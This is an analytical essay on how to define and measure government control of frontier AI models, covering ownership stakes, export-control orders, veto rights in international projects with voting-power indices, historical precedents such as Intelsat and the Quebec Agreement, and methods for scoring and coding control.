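Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The public fund's stake would depend on the tax base. If a company issued new shares equal to half of its existing ones, the fund would own a third of the company. If the fund received half of all the shares, it would own 50%, just short of a majority. Either stake could make the fund one of the largest shareholders if the shares carried votes, but non-voting shares would give it no formal say over a model. Some definitions of nationalisation would still include a non-voting stake. The longest Manifold checklist, for example, treats compulsory profit-sharing as a sign of soft nationalisation.

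Kalash would keep his proposed public fund for non-voting shares separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and give any board seats to independent trustees. He worries that a government with a financial interest in a company might otherwise regulate it leniently. He would also let the state negotiate "access rights" and place essential model infrastructure in escrow, where a third party would hold it in case the company failed. If that infrastructure included the weights, and the government could claim them, the escrow arrangement would matter more for control than the shares.

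Foreign customers may not care about such distinctions. Buntz quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, who predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by its government and compared this to American distrust of Huawei. He may be overstating this, since investors and customers still deal with partly state-owned companies. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to depend on a model has reason to ask what the owner could do later. Under investment law, powers likewise count "whether or not exercised".

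### The day before the order

Did the US government control who could use Fable 5 on 11 June 2026? It had not yet sent the letter, and Anthropic was choosing its own users. A day later the government had caused many users to lose access, though the law had not changed.

If only exercised powers count, the government gained control of the model on 12 June and had less of it from 1 July, when international access returned. This test has the advantage of using events that people can document. But anyone who relied on it on 11 June would have badly misjudged what could happen to the model the next day.

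If unused powers count as control, the government had this control all along, and had it over every other American company with a comparable model. The same reasoning applies to any strong state. China's government, for example, has wide powers over companies on its territory whether or not it owns 1% of them. The word "controlled" would then no longer distinguish one company from another.

The two positions partly answer different questions. A government's general powers help in judging whether it could stop a dangerous model in a crisis, and for that purpose it does not matter that every company is subject to them. Because they apply to every company, however, they are nearly useless for judging whether one is closer to the state than another. Special rights, such as a golden share or a contract clause, and a record of how officials have treated each company are better evidence for that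 comparison.

An unused power should also count for more if officials could use it against the company immediately. The export-control power met that test on 11 June. An order to supply a model under its normal terms probably meets it while Title I is in force. An order to retrain a model is doubtful because a court might block it, and seizing the company would seem to need an act of Congress, not just a president's signature.

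### Compliance in advance

Counting only the powers a government has used can also make a company look more independent than it is, because a company that expects an order may do what officials want before they issue one.

Suppose a company thinks refusing a government request carries a one-in-ten chance of an order that would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $200 million, so the company has a financial reason to grant any request that costs less. If a recent example persuades it that the chance is one in two, it has a reason to grant requests costing up to $1 billion. Officials may then issue fewer orders, because fewer companies refuse requests. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of the government's influence, since it can fall as that influence grows.

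Companies also have reasons to cooperate other than compliance in advance. Officials may know about threats that companies don't, and companies don't want to release a model that causes a disaster. Anthropic said that it had worked with the US and British governments for weeks before Fable's launch to test the model's safeguards. After 12 June it became harder to tell why a company joined the voluntary review scheme, because companies could see what might happen if officials became worried about a model.

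The best evidence of control is a company reversing a decision it has already announced. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026. Lau and colleagues recount that the board said on 17 November it did not intend to bring him back, but had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. Trump confirmed that he had called into a board meeting, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law*.

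The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had also discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage. The Act does not let a president appoint a chief executive, but one official told the paper that it could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would have hurt the company's profits. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* adds that a Pentagon official denied the conversations took place, and that a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the discussions as a threat. It isn't clear that anyone at Nvidia heard about them.

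The reversal within six days is good evidence that political pressure influenced the board, but shareholders' losses alone might have changed the directors' minds. Nvidia had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after the resignation. The Defense Production Act's role is even more doubtful. Choosing a company's chief executive is one of the standard indicators of control over it, but one successful intervention doesn't show that the president has a standing power to make that choice.

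Compliance in advance is hardest to detect when a company never announces its original plan. A developer might drop a customer or delay a model because it expects objections from Washington, and describe this as an ordinary business decision. Internal documents or former staff could reveal the reason. Without them, an observer can look for government requests shortly before the decision and check whether similar companies beyond the government's reach decided differently. Foreign companies may differ for many other reasons, so this comparison can provide evidence for or against pressure but will rarely prove it.

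## How should veto rights in an international project count?

When several governments build an AI model together, usually none of them can run it alone, but some or all can stop the others from running it. For example, a treaty might allow the model to answer military queries only if every member consents. Each member then has negative control over those queries, but none has positive control. Whether any one government "controls" the model depends on how much a veto counts.

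How a veto should count also depends on what happens when members disagree. If all members must agree before a query runs, any one of them can stop it. But if they must all agree before halting an agent that is already working, any one of them can keep it running. People call both powers vetoes, so a description of a project should specify which decision each veto blocks.

### Three rules for shared control

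- **Sole action:** a state controls the project only if it can act without any other member's consent.
- **Half the power:** a state controls the project if it has at least half of the decision-making power, as in the forecasting definition based on half of the important decisions.
- **Any veto:** a state controls the project if it can block the others.

Suppose the members decide everything in one council, where a proposal needs more than half of the votes. Under the sole-action rule, at most one member counts as a controller, and often none does. Under the half-power rule, two members can count as controllers, but only if each has exactly half of the power. Under the any-veto rule, the number of controllers can range from none to the whole membership.

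If three governments have one vote each and decide by simple majority, none of them is a controller under any of the rules. Any two can outvote the third, so no member can act alone, has half the power or has a veto. But together the three decide everything about the model, so a project can be entirely under government control without any single state controlling it. A forecaster who asks about "government control" therefore needs to say whether a group of governments counts.

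### Votes and voting power

To apply the half-power rule, we need a measure of power, and the number of votes is a poor one. Suppose states A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 51. A can't pass anything alone, but nothing passes without A, because B and C have only 50 votes between them. Neither B nor C has a veto, because A can pass a proposal with either, so B has no more power than C despite its ten extra votes.

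The normalised Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. A coalition is a group of members that vote yes, and a member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. The member's index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

| Coalition | Votes | Result | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
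| A, B or C alone | 50, 30 or 20 | Loses | – |
| B and C | 50 | Loses | – |
| A and B | 80 | Wins | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | Wins | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | Wins | A |

A is critical three times, and B and C once each, which makes five in total. Their Banzhaf indices are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal, meaning that its votes first take the coalition to 51. Three members can join in six orders. B is pivotal in the order A-B-C, and C is pivotal in A-C-B. A is pivotal in the other four, where it joins second or last. The indices are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

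If the same three states must decide unanimously, the only winning coalition contains all of them, and each is critical to it. The last to join is always pivotal, and each state is last in two of the six possible orders. Both indices therefore give every state 1/3.

| Decision rule | Sole action | Half the power | Any veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes of 100 | Nobody | A | A |
| Unanimity | Nobody | Nobody | A, B and C |

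Under unanimity, A can do nothing that C can't, even though A still has half of the votes. Measuring power by votes would therefore wrongly identify A as the controller.

Moving one vote from A to C would change these results substantially, because B and C could then pass proposals without A, with 51 votes between them.

| Votes of A, B and C | A's Banzhaf index | A's Shapley–Shubik index | Can A act alone? | Has A a veto? |
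|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 30, 21 | 1/3 | 1/3 | No | No |
| 50, 30, 20 | 3/5 | 2/3 | No | Yes |
| 51, 30, 19 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

### What the indices leave out

The indices don't distinguish between a rule that everyone must agree and a rule that anyone may act. Suppose any one of the three states may run any query it likes. Every coalition then wins, but a member is critical only when it is alone, so each state again has a Banzhaf index of 1/3. The Shapley–Shubik index is also 1/3, because whoever comes first is pivotal. Unanimity produces the same numbers, even though it prevents any state from running a query alone, which is about the largest difference there could be in query control.

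Both indices also rest on the assumption that the council's votes decide what happens to the model. If the model runs in A's data centre, A's officials can switch it off or run it regardless of how the council votes. If B has a complete copy of the weights and enough chips, it can leave the project and run the model alone. The other members could perhaps sue or impose sanctions, but their vetoes would no longer stop B's queries.

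An index also describes only one voting rule, while a real treaty may use several. A state might have a veto over deployment, one vote in nine on the budget and no say about individual queries. An average of these would not describe its position on any of them. And because the indices treat all coalitions or orders as equally likely, they understate the influence of a state whose closest ally always votes with it.

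### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use nuclear weapons against anyone else "without each other's consent", or give others information about them except by mutual consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials, subject to the governments' control. Canada's seat on the committee did not give it a veto over the use of the weapons.

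On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee at the Pentagon that the British government agreed to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, according to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). The committee noted that the two governments had agreed that the United States should use it. An editorial footnote adds that the Quebec Agreement required British consent.

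On paper, neither country could act alone, so neither counts as a controller under the sole-action rule. Both count under the half-power rule and the any-veto rule, because unanimity between two members gives each a veto and exactly half of the power. These results fit the text of the agreement but not the physical situation. The United States had the bombs, the aircraft and the main plants. It could have broken the agreement, with some diplomatic damage, but Britain could not have dropped a bomb in 1945 even by breaking it. A British refusal might still have mattered a good deal, since the two countries were close wartime allies, but its effect would have depended on American willingness to respect it.

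In his memoirs, quoted in the US State Department's *Editor's Note*, Truman wrote that the final decision on "where and when" to use the bomb was his. This is compatible with the British veto, which covered whether to use the bomb against a third country but did not let Britain choose the target or date.

The arrangement did not last long after the war. According to later US State Department records, Roosevelt and Churchill reached an understanding in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. But Congress cut off most sharing of nuclear information by statute in 1946, and Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948. When one partner has nearly all the equipment, the other's veto may last only while the first finds the partnership useful.

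### Weighted votes at Intelsat, equal votes at CERN

Intelsat was the international organisation that built and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Its founders gave the United States most of the votes. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the US share began at 60.1%, and a limit on new members' votes kept it from ever falling below 50.5%.

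The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the voting rules that the founders adopted in 1964. The committee would try to be unanimous. If it failed, a majority of votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win alone. But the United States could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum needed at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member held.

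For fourteen listed matters, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, the United States, had. At the starting shares, the threshold was 72.6 votes. The other members had 39.9 in total, so they could pass nothing on the list without the United States, and it needed 12.5 votes from them. After 60 days without agreement, the margin fell to 8.5 for certain decisions on satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, enough for the United States to pass those decisions without the European members, who could delay them but not block them permanently.

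Some of the fourteen matters, such as the adjustment of accounts and payments on withdrawal, mainly protected members' money. They resemble the minority protections that American investment rules don't treat as control. A say over the type of satellite was more important because that choice shaped the whole system. The Communications Satellite Corporation, an American company, managed the system under the committee's general policies, so it ran much of the daily work regardless of the votes.

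The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, removed the American veto. Under the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A state with 40% could block the first route, but the others could still use the second unless at least three more governors withheld their support. The any-veto rule would therefore count the United States as a controller in 1964 but not in 1973, even though it could still cast far more votes than an equal share.

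CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote in its council, although their contributions differ greatly. The council has more than 20 members and decides by simple majority, so no state has a veto or close to half of the power. Under each of the three rules, no single state controls the laboratory, but the member states control it collectively.

CERN may be a poor model for advanced AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that CERN is mainly a scientific project without significant military uses, which makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. A government may accept being outvoted on a particle accelerator but not on a system that could affect its security.

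These cases suggest counting a veto as a share of control over the decisions it covers, and giving it more weight if the holder can enforce it without the other members' help. Britain had a broad veto over use but little means of enforcing it. The European veto at Intelsat was narrower and sometimes only temporary, but the other members could not hold a valid vote without following the rules. Calling both Britain and the European states "controllers" would hide these differences, and the sole-action rule would ignore their influence.

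### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies to pay for and carry out the largest training runs. His preferred comparison is the US-led F-35 fighter programme. Its partners belong to tiers that reflect how much they pay, and a partner's tier affects what technology it receives and when it gets the aircraft. Membership of such a programme doesn't by itself imply a veto, and a partner in a lower tier might have little more say than an early customer.

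Allies could still have influence through what they supply. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are essential to making advanced chips, and Belfield thinks that allies could at least slow an American project by withholding such supplies. This gives them leverage over future training, but it would do little to stop the United States from running a query on chips it already had.

Belfield's paper also describes a technical veto, in which chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. He calls this "akin to distributing a veto". If the partnership adopted it, the any-veto rule would count every party as a controller of training. Each could enforce its refusal without going to court, provided that nobody bypassed the chips' safeguards. But the approval would apply to the start of a training run, so whoever held the finished weights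 could run queries without asking the others, unless the chips also required approval for inference.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat's early rules could suit an AI project because they kept the United States in the lead while giving its allies some influence. They do not specify the project's membership or votes. MacAskill proposes both in a later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong.

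The project would have nine founding members. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%. Other members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies could invest but not vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. On those questions, the other states would have at most 48% of the votes and zero power by either index.

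Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. They include the choice of the company that develops the model, limits on the model's intended behaviour, deployment, and publication of the weights. The United States could veto any of these, because nobody could reach two-thirds without it. To pass a decision if everyone voted, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, which the eight other founders together would have barely enough votes to supply.

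How the project counted non-voting shares could matter more than this. If companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which would let it make major decisions alone.

The note's main proposal, unlike its draft treaty, guards against this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, the United States would need five of the others. Suppose the other votes are easy to find, so this requirement is the only obstacle. The United States is then critical to 93 winning coalitions and each of the other founders to 35, which gives it a normalised Banzhaf index of 93/373, or about 25%. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 4/9, or about 44%. Both are below half, so under the half-power rule no one controls major decisions, even though the United States has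 a majority of the votes and a veto.

The list of major decisions does not include individual queries or the start of a training run. The United States could therefore probably decide both by simple majority, within the limits approved by two-thirds of the votes on deployment, model behaviour and safe development. It would then have positive control over much of the project's daily work, but only a veto over whether to deploy a model.

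Different rules would apply to the machines. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop queries that it had no chance of blocking by vote, and there would be nine controllers under the any-veto rule. The note, also published as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept this. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. A founder could then reduce the project's capacity but not stop the model everywhere.

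The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would take at least two-thirds of the founders. Six of the eight other founders could do this without the United States, despite its council veto over deployment. They would have data centres on their own territory. Encryption protects the weights less well once the model is running, because the chips need a usable copy. Unless the hardware kept that copy secret from whoever ran it, a data centre's host could try to seize it and leave the project.

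### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy their shares. In its example of a single American company, each country might hold up to about 20%. Foreign governments could vote as shareholders but would have no veto unless the company's charter gave them one.

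The number of shares could be misleading here too. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million one-vote shares and 1,000 thousand-vote shares, the thousand-vote shares would make up about 0.1% of the total but have half the votes. A government that owned 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, would then have about 10% of the votes.

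The company would hold the weights and choose its products, customers and conditions of use, so it would normally decide which queries ran. The US government could still block dangerous development or deployment by law, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. The government would keep a good deal of negative control and give up some of its unused powers to take positive control.

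Other governments could regulate the company's products in their own territory and, as a last resort, seize data centres there. If the any-veto rule counted the power to keep a product out of one country, almost every government would count as a controller. The rule is more useful if it covers only powers to stop the model's development or its use in other countries. The United States would then usually be the only government to qualify.

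| Proposal | Who could block training? | Who could block deployment? | Who could block a single query? | Who would hold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's allied partnership | Every party, if the chips required joint approval | Depends on the partners' agreement | Whoever ran the model, and others only if the agreement or the chips let them | Depends on the partners' agreement |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | The US by vote; other founders if they could use the kill switches alone | The US, or enough other members together | The US by vote; other founders if they could use the kill switches alone | The founders, in encrypted parts; data centres while the model ran |
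| Bostrom's open global investment | The company and the US government | The company and the US government; other governments in their own territory | The company; governments through general rules | The company |

A forecaster could get three different answers on whether the US government would control the model in "Intelsat for AGI". Under the sole-action rule, it would control ordinary decisions but not deployment, unless non-voting shares changed the result. Under the any-veto rule, it would control both, but New Zealand may count as controlling them too. Under the test for a US-government-led project, the answer is probably no, because the United States might decide on training but would own the finished model jointly with other members and could not deploy it without their votes.

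## Can the criteria be combined into one scale?

The arrangements described so far differ in who decides on training, who holds the weights, who controls queries, who can change or withdraw the model, and who else can run it. A forecaster or a contracting official would often prefer one number, or a plain yes or no. The OECD, which publishes several composite indices, considers them much easier to interpret than a collection of separate indicators, but warns that users often misread them because they can't see how the makers built them.

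### Four ways to combine criteria

If all the criteria must hold, a government that fails any one of them does not count as controlling the model. The definition of a US-government-led project works this way, requiring both authority over training and possession of the final model. The rule suits criteria that are each necessary. But every added criterion makes a government less likely to qualify, even if it meets all the others.

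If any one criterion is enough, many companies qualify. Kalash in effect uses this rule, which lets him conclude that nationalisation has already begun. One of his examples is India, where the government might reportedly take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support. The rule would put Sarvam in the same category as a company that needed a minister's signature for every training run.

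Manifold's checklist for hard nationalisation requires most of its signs to be present. This avoids the extremes of requiring only one sign or all of them, but the result depends on how the checklist divides up the signs. If it splits "authority over training" into starting, pausing and stopping a run, training counts three times, although the arrangement is the same.

A weighted score gives each criterion a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. It uses more of the information, since a shared power can earn half marks. But a high score on one criterion can make up for the absence of another.

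### What indices of democracy do about a missing condition

Political scientists met the same problem in measuring democracy. Munck and Verkuilen (2016), in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, a Portuguese translation of a 2003 paper, describe an index they built for a United Nations report on Latin America. The index multiplies four scores, each from 0 to 1, for whether all adults can vote, whether the voting is clean, whether parties and candidates can stand freely, and whether elections really fill the main offices.

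They multiply because they think a country that completely lacks any one of these isn't a democracy at all. Their example is the Soviet-type system, where every adult could vote but had no choice of candidates, and the winners had no real power. If such a state scores 1 for suffrage and 1 for clean voting but 0 for the other two, the average is 0.5, which suggests half a democracy, while the product is 0.

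Multiplying scores makes a country with minor faults on every measure look rather bad, though. Four scores of 0.8 have an average of 0.8 but a product of only 0.41. A single zero also makes the whole product zero, so Munck and Verkuilen give a zero only in extreme cases and on convincing evidence.

They also tried three other rules on the same data: the lowest of the four scores, the geometric mean and the ordinary average. All four rules put the cases in much the same order, although the mean score ranged from 0.82 for the product to 0.92 for the ordinary average. I doubt that the choice of rule would matter so little for AI. Many of their cases had full marks on most components, so the rules gave similar results. In the earlier decades, authoritarian governments also tended to suppress everything at once. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the parts of a scale move together,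 was 0.95 for 1960–1985 and fell to 0.23 for 1990–2002. A government more often has some powers over an AI model but not others. Los Alamos has a working copy of o3 but had no say in its training, and the ranking of a case like this depends largely on the rule.

Political scientists also disagree about whether to use a scale at all. According to *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy* (2015), critics say that yes-or-no measures group very different cases together and handle borderline cases poorly. Defenders reply that a cutoff well grounded in theory can identify the condition that matters most, though the paper describes this claim as hard to sustain. A committee of the US National Academies listed aggregation as a recurring problem with democracy indicators and preferred separate measures for different sectors.

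### Gradings proposed for AI

A proposal to describe growing government control as "soft nationalisation" gives the most detailed grading for AI. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers covering management, operations, security and finance, and many of the sets run from light to heavy control. For example, officials could first make a company report its main customers, then require identity checks, then require advance approval of large contracts, then ban whole categories of foreign user. The heaviest measure would make a government agency the only distributor.

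The proposal applies the levers to three imagined scenarios:

- **Low control:** in 2027 rival countries lure away American researchers, and the US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel.
- **Medium control:** in 2029 China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government puts representatives on AI companies' boards and requires permits for advanced chips.
- **High control:** in 2035 the US government buys a biotechnology start-up whose AI can design targeted viruses, and bans similar research elsewhere.

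These labels seem reasonable, but the proposal has no rule for combining levers, so two readers could easily grade a fourth scenario differently. One reader objected that some levers, such as ordinary government contracts, don't amount to soft nationalisation by themselves. The proposers agreed that the label doesn't hold for individual cases.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, uses a shorter scale. Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like* reports that Hammond sees buying a company outright as the bluntest degree of nationalisation. He thinks this is implausible, partly because the companies are so expensive and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He is more sympathetic to giving the public part of the gains, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund. He thinks Washington is much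 more likely to steer companies through purchasing rules, military contracts, export controls and public pressure.

Hammond's degrees make sense as a scale of ownership, but a scale of control would order them differently, with the export-control order of June 2026 above a fund of non-voting shares. A fund with more rights could rank higher. Ufberg reports that Senator Sanders wants his proposed fund to have voting shares and board seats, neither of which Hammond endorses.

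Kalash also ranks public stakes. The mildest version is a small non-voting stake, and a stronger one spends the returns on things such as public computing power and retraining. The most direct pays dividends to citizens, as Alaska does with its resource wealth. At each step the public gets its money more directly, but the government gains no more power over a model.

### Six arrangements scored

The scores below illustrate how the rules behave and are not measurements of real contracts. A government gets 1 if it has the power alone, ½ if it shares the power or has only a veto, and 0 if someone else has it. For custody, it gets 1 if it holds a working copy itself, and ½ if a host keeps the copy for it or it holds only part of one. For exclusivity, it gets 1 if nobody can run the model without its consent, ½ if only the developer can, and 0 if outside customers can too.

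The table rests on some assumptions about each arrangement:

- In the classified cloud with limits, the company's own software blocks forbidden queries. In both cloud cases the host follows the government's instructions, and changes to the model need the agreement of both the company and the government.
- The laboratory can run the company's weights and switch them off, but encryption stops it from retraining them.
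- The contractor trains when officials tell it to, delivers weights that they can alter, and keeps a copy.
- The three states decide everything unanimously, and the row describes one of them.

| Arrangement | Training | Custody of weights | Query control | Change or withdraw | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency buys ordinary access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Classified cloud, with use limits | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
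| Classified cloud, without limits | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Company's weights on a national laboratory's machines | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Model built to order by a contractor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Three-state project with vetoes | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

For the yes-or-no rules, a criterion holds only if it scores 1. The average gives all five equal weight.

| Arrangement | All five hold | Any one holds | At least three hold | Average | Product |
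|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud, with limits | No | No | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cloud, without limits | No | Yes | No | 0.4 | 0 |
| Laboratory | No | Yes | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contractor | No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Three-state project | No | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.06 |

No arrangement meets all five criteria, because even the contractor has kept a copy of the model. If meeting any one is enough, four arrangements pass, including the three-state project, in which our government can't get any answer from the model without the consent of two other governments.

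The average also ranks that project above the laboratory, even though the laboratory can run any query tonight. Doubling the weights for custody and queries reverses the order, with 0.64 for the laboratory and 0.57 for the project. Neither set of weights is obviously right. Both averages favour whoever holds a copy, because custody, query control and the power to change a model tend to go together, so one fact can be counted three times.

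The product avoids this kind of compensation, but it gives the laboratory and the ordinary customer the same score because neither had any part in the training. That is fair when judging who could have prevented the model from being built, but plainly wrong when judging who can use it.

Equal scores can also describe nearly opposite situations. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the scale above, this might earn ½ each for queries, withdrawal and exclusivity, and 0 for training and custody. The average is 0.3, the same as for the classified cloud with limits. But in the cloud case the government uses a model and restricts nobody else, while in the case Constantin describes it restricts other users and may have no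 access itself.

A half mark also doesn't show which powers a government has. The three-state project scores ½ on training because our government can stop a run but can't start one. For someone worried about a dangerous model, the power to stop it is the only power that matters, so the project should get full marks.

A better method is to start with a question, choose the criteria necessary for a yes, and take the lowest score among them. If the question is whether officials could use the model against the company's wishes, custody and query control are both necessary. The laboratory and the contractor's customer then score 1, the two clouds and the three-state project score ½, and ordinary access scores 0. If the question is whether the government led the project, roughly as the IAPS study defines it, the necessary criteria are training and custody. The contractor's customer still scores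 1 and the three-state project still scores ½, but the laboratory drops to 0. Any published result should appear beside all five scores, so that readers with a different question can work out their own answer.

### What outsiders can see

Some of these scores are much easier to check than others. All of a model's users notice when it disappears, and a company may disclose a restriction itself. Alberto's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 began as a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request, and cites a report by The Information that officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the government asked and the company agreed, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

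A law would be easier to score than a series of requests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of any advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If it passed, the government's power over companies might change little, but coders could cite a statute instead of inferring a veto from press reports.

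Custody and query control are the hardest criteria for outsiders to observe. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, notes that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first leading AI company authorised to deploy its models on classified US networks. The authorisation is public, but much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov's technical arrangements comes from the lawsuits of 2026, and most contracts never reach a court. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reports that the operators allowed to use Mythos had to accept far stricter terms, but does not specify them.

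Coders should therefore record "unknown" as a range, not as zero. If they can't tell whether the laboratory may retrain its copy, the score for changing or withdrawing the model lies between 0.5 and 1, and the average lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The product of the scores is 0 either way, because the government had no say in training.

Every score also needs a date. Munck and Verkuilen gave each country one score a year, which was awkward for Peru, where two disputed elections, an inauguration and the president's resignation all fell in 2000. They put the elections under 2000 and the correction under 2001. An annual score for Fable 5 could miss the suspension of June 2026, since it lasted less than three weeks.

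### Judges and coders

When the wording of a forecasting question is unclear, forecasters can ask a panel to decide. One existing council of AI experts takes requests from forecasting projects before the event and keeps a database of its verdicts. It can choose the judges for each verdict at random, which makes it harder for either side to pick a friendly judge. Some proposed questions also let a council answer with a probability, which is useful when the contract that would settle the question is secret.

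Panels are better at some questions than others. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* explains that research on experts gives a fairly optimistic picture in stable fields with clear rules, such as physics and chess, and a more pessimistic one in unpredictable fields. Whether a contract lets officials halt a training run is closer to the first kind of question than whether the company would have given in anyway. A panel should answer the latter separately so that its guess doesn't affect the other scores. Judges with security clearances could read a classified contract and publish only their scores, but the government that grants the clearances would have some influence over who judges it.

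Two coders should score the same cases independently before anyone relies on the scores. Munck and Verkuilen had no time for this. One person did the initial coding over several months, and groups of specialists then discussed it. Munck and Verkuilen simulated other coders by shifting the scores up or down, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that small biases wouldn't have mattered much, but not whether two real people would read a rule differently.

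Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most answers are "no". Suppose two coders each judge 50 arrangements and each finds five under government control, but only two of the five are the same. They agree on those two and on 42 others, or 88% of the cases. If each had picked five at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

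A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.33 is poor. Kappa can be low simply because "yes" is rare, so the coders should also publish the counts. For scores of 0, ½ and 1, weighted kappa treats a gap of ½ as a smaller disagreement than a gap of 1. The coders should calculate kappa separately for each criterion, because good agreement on exclusivity could otherwise hide poor agreement on training.

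It also helps to run the test twice, first giving both coders the same documents and then having each do the research alone. If they disagree when using the same documents, the definition is probably unclear. For example, they may differ on whether a veto on training counts as deciding "whether and when" it happens. If they disagree only when researching alone, the cause is more likely to be missing evidence.

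A language model could be an additional coder. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses such models to write forecasting questions and later resolve them. A language model could cheaply recheck hundreds of public arrangements whenever someone changed a definition. But it would have no more information about classified contracts than other outsiders do, and several runs of one model could agree just because they repeat the same mistake.
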